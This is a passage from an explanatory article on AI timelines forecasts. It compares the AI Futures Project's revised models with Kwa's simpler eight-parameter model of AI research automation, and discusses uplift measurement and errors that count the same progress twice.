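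In most simulations compute keeps growing, so research can accelerate even when taste alone would not be enough. Since a revision in mid-2026, the simulated leading company has had to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

### Why the dates moved

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 forecast from a comparable version of the AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this delay to a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. It attributes about one year each to slower growth of compute and staff, to adding experiment compute to the model, and to updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon.

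AI has a smaller effect in the new model partly because the new model corrects mistakes in the old one. The old model assumed that if AI kept research twice as productive, software would keep growing twice as fast. The forecasters had not noticed that this ignores diminishing returns, which account for the difference between 3.1 and 4.6 years in the worked example. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated the speedup before the milestone.

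Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo's estimate of its current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% success rate on three-year tasks to the same rate on one-year tasks. None of these changes concerned compute. The mid-2026 revision moved the forecasts only slightly earlier and clarified that they assume development as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown.

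### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which describes whether longer time horizons become easier to reach, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa therefore built a model with eight parameters and no time horizon, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With the exponents renamed, its equations are

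*dA/dt ∝ (L / (1 − f))<sup>a</sup> · C<sup>c</sup> · A<sup>1−β</sup>*

*f = 1 / (1 + (E<sub>50</sub> / (C·A))<sup>v</sup>)*

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *E<sub>50</sub>* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of these tasks, and *v* measures how quickly automation rises after that. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 50% automation each remaining task gets twice the human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. In the model, AI never automates every task, and automated tasks never cause delays.

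Compute appears in both equations, because more chips improve the models that do the research and allow more experiments. Kwa uses a single quantity for both and assumes it grows 2.6x a year until 2029. Growth then drops to 2x a year and declines to 1.25x by 2058. Software efficiency initially grows 5x a year, which puts *s* at 63% in January 2026 (own arithmetic).

The model's median forecast for 99% automation of AI research is 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year). In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's. Kwa is less certain overall than these results suggest, and he has not thought much about the exact parameter values.

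Most of the growth in research output in these results comes from compute. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, the exponent is 0.21 for labour and 0.69 for compute. Between January 2026 and mid-2032, a larger human staff and automation together multiply research output by about 4, while compute multiplies it by almost 40. Extrapolating effective compute at its January 2026 growth rate gives nearly the same date, with automation reaching 99% in September 2031. The speedup from AI thus only roughly offsets slower compute growth and diminishing returns (own arithmetic throughout).

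Kwa combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. Lifland told him that the AI Futures Model avoids this function because it allows infinite progress with infinite compute, which Kwa finds less implausible than Lifland does. Kwa also argues that the choice matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that this isn't true of their own model, where AI eventually automates all coding, but accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model.

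### The dispute over measuring uplift

Kwa wants forecasters to rely on uplift, the speedup that AI gives researchers or programmers, instead of the time horizon. He argues that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates. In his model, a 1.6x uplift at the start of 2026 would mean that AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If AI was doing at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising fast enough to make dates as late as 2049 unlikely.

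The AI Futures forecasters answered that they had too little evidence about current uplift, or about its trend, to expect much narrower ranges. They and Kwa agreed that uplift might plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026. The 1.6x that Kwa had taken from their website was out of date and should have been 1.8x. If automation follows Kwa's curve and effective compute keeps growing at its 2025 rate, this correction shortens the time to 95% automation from 3.9 years to 2.7 (own arithmetic).

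Both figures are parallel labour speedups. In the AI Futures Model, 1.8 times the coding labour is equivalent to a serial coding speedup of about 1.34x. In Kwa's model, with a labour exponent of 0.21, the same increase in labour makes software progress 1.13x as fast (own arithmetic).

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from coding uplift. A simplified version of this forecast needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling of the gain above 1x every five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from Anthropic's staff estimate of 4x and the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derived from such surveys, it takes nine months. With a current uplift of 1.2x and the five-month doubling time, it takes 33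 months (own arithmetic). The forecasters think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but note that a constant bias would distort the doubling time much less than the level.

### Counting the same progress twice

The worked example assumed that the five remaining years were years without AI's help. Forecasters usually get such a figure by extending a recent trend, to which AI has already contributed. If AI had made software progress 1.2x as fast while the trend formed, total progress was already 1.12 times the pace without AI. A software speedup of 2x then raises the pace from 1.12 to 1.6, a gain of 1.43x, and the wait is 3.5 years instead of 3.1. In general, the pace relative to the trend is

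*[s·m + (1 − s)·k] / [s·m<sub>0</sub> + (1 − s)]*

where *m<sub>0</sub>* is the software speedup that the trend already contains (own arithmetic, with *s* measured without AI).

The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model. The model calculated how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires using the growth that people alone would have achieved, but its forecast used the faster growth that includes AI's help. Suppose effective compute would grow 10x a year without AI but actually grows 13x, and the time horizon doubles three times a year. The model would calculate that 10x growth produces the three doublings, then forecast about 11% too many doublings a year from 13x growth (own arithmetic). The forecasters corrected this in 2026 because AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

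A forecast can count compute growth twice in the same way. Past software progress already reflects growth in experiments, so a forecaster who adds experiment compute as a separate input has to recalibrate the effect of research on software. A trend may also include a burst of compute growth that can't last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the time horizon had grown faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. They can't keep scaling it up at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected the time horizon's growth to slow again. But in the next update he adopted the faster doubling time because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

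An observed speedup of total progress, such as METR's 1.9x for Anthropic, should not go into the formula as *m*. The 1.9x applies only to distances measured at the pace before October 2025. A forecast that extends the trend since then already includes this speedup, so it should add only further expected speedup.

The same overlap limits how much confidence a forecaster should take from agreement between methods. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo found that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. But all three have grown with the same models and expansion of compute, and the AI Futures Model projects them all with the same growth assumptions. If compute growth slows more than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early.
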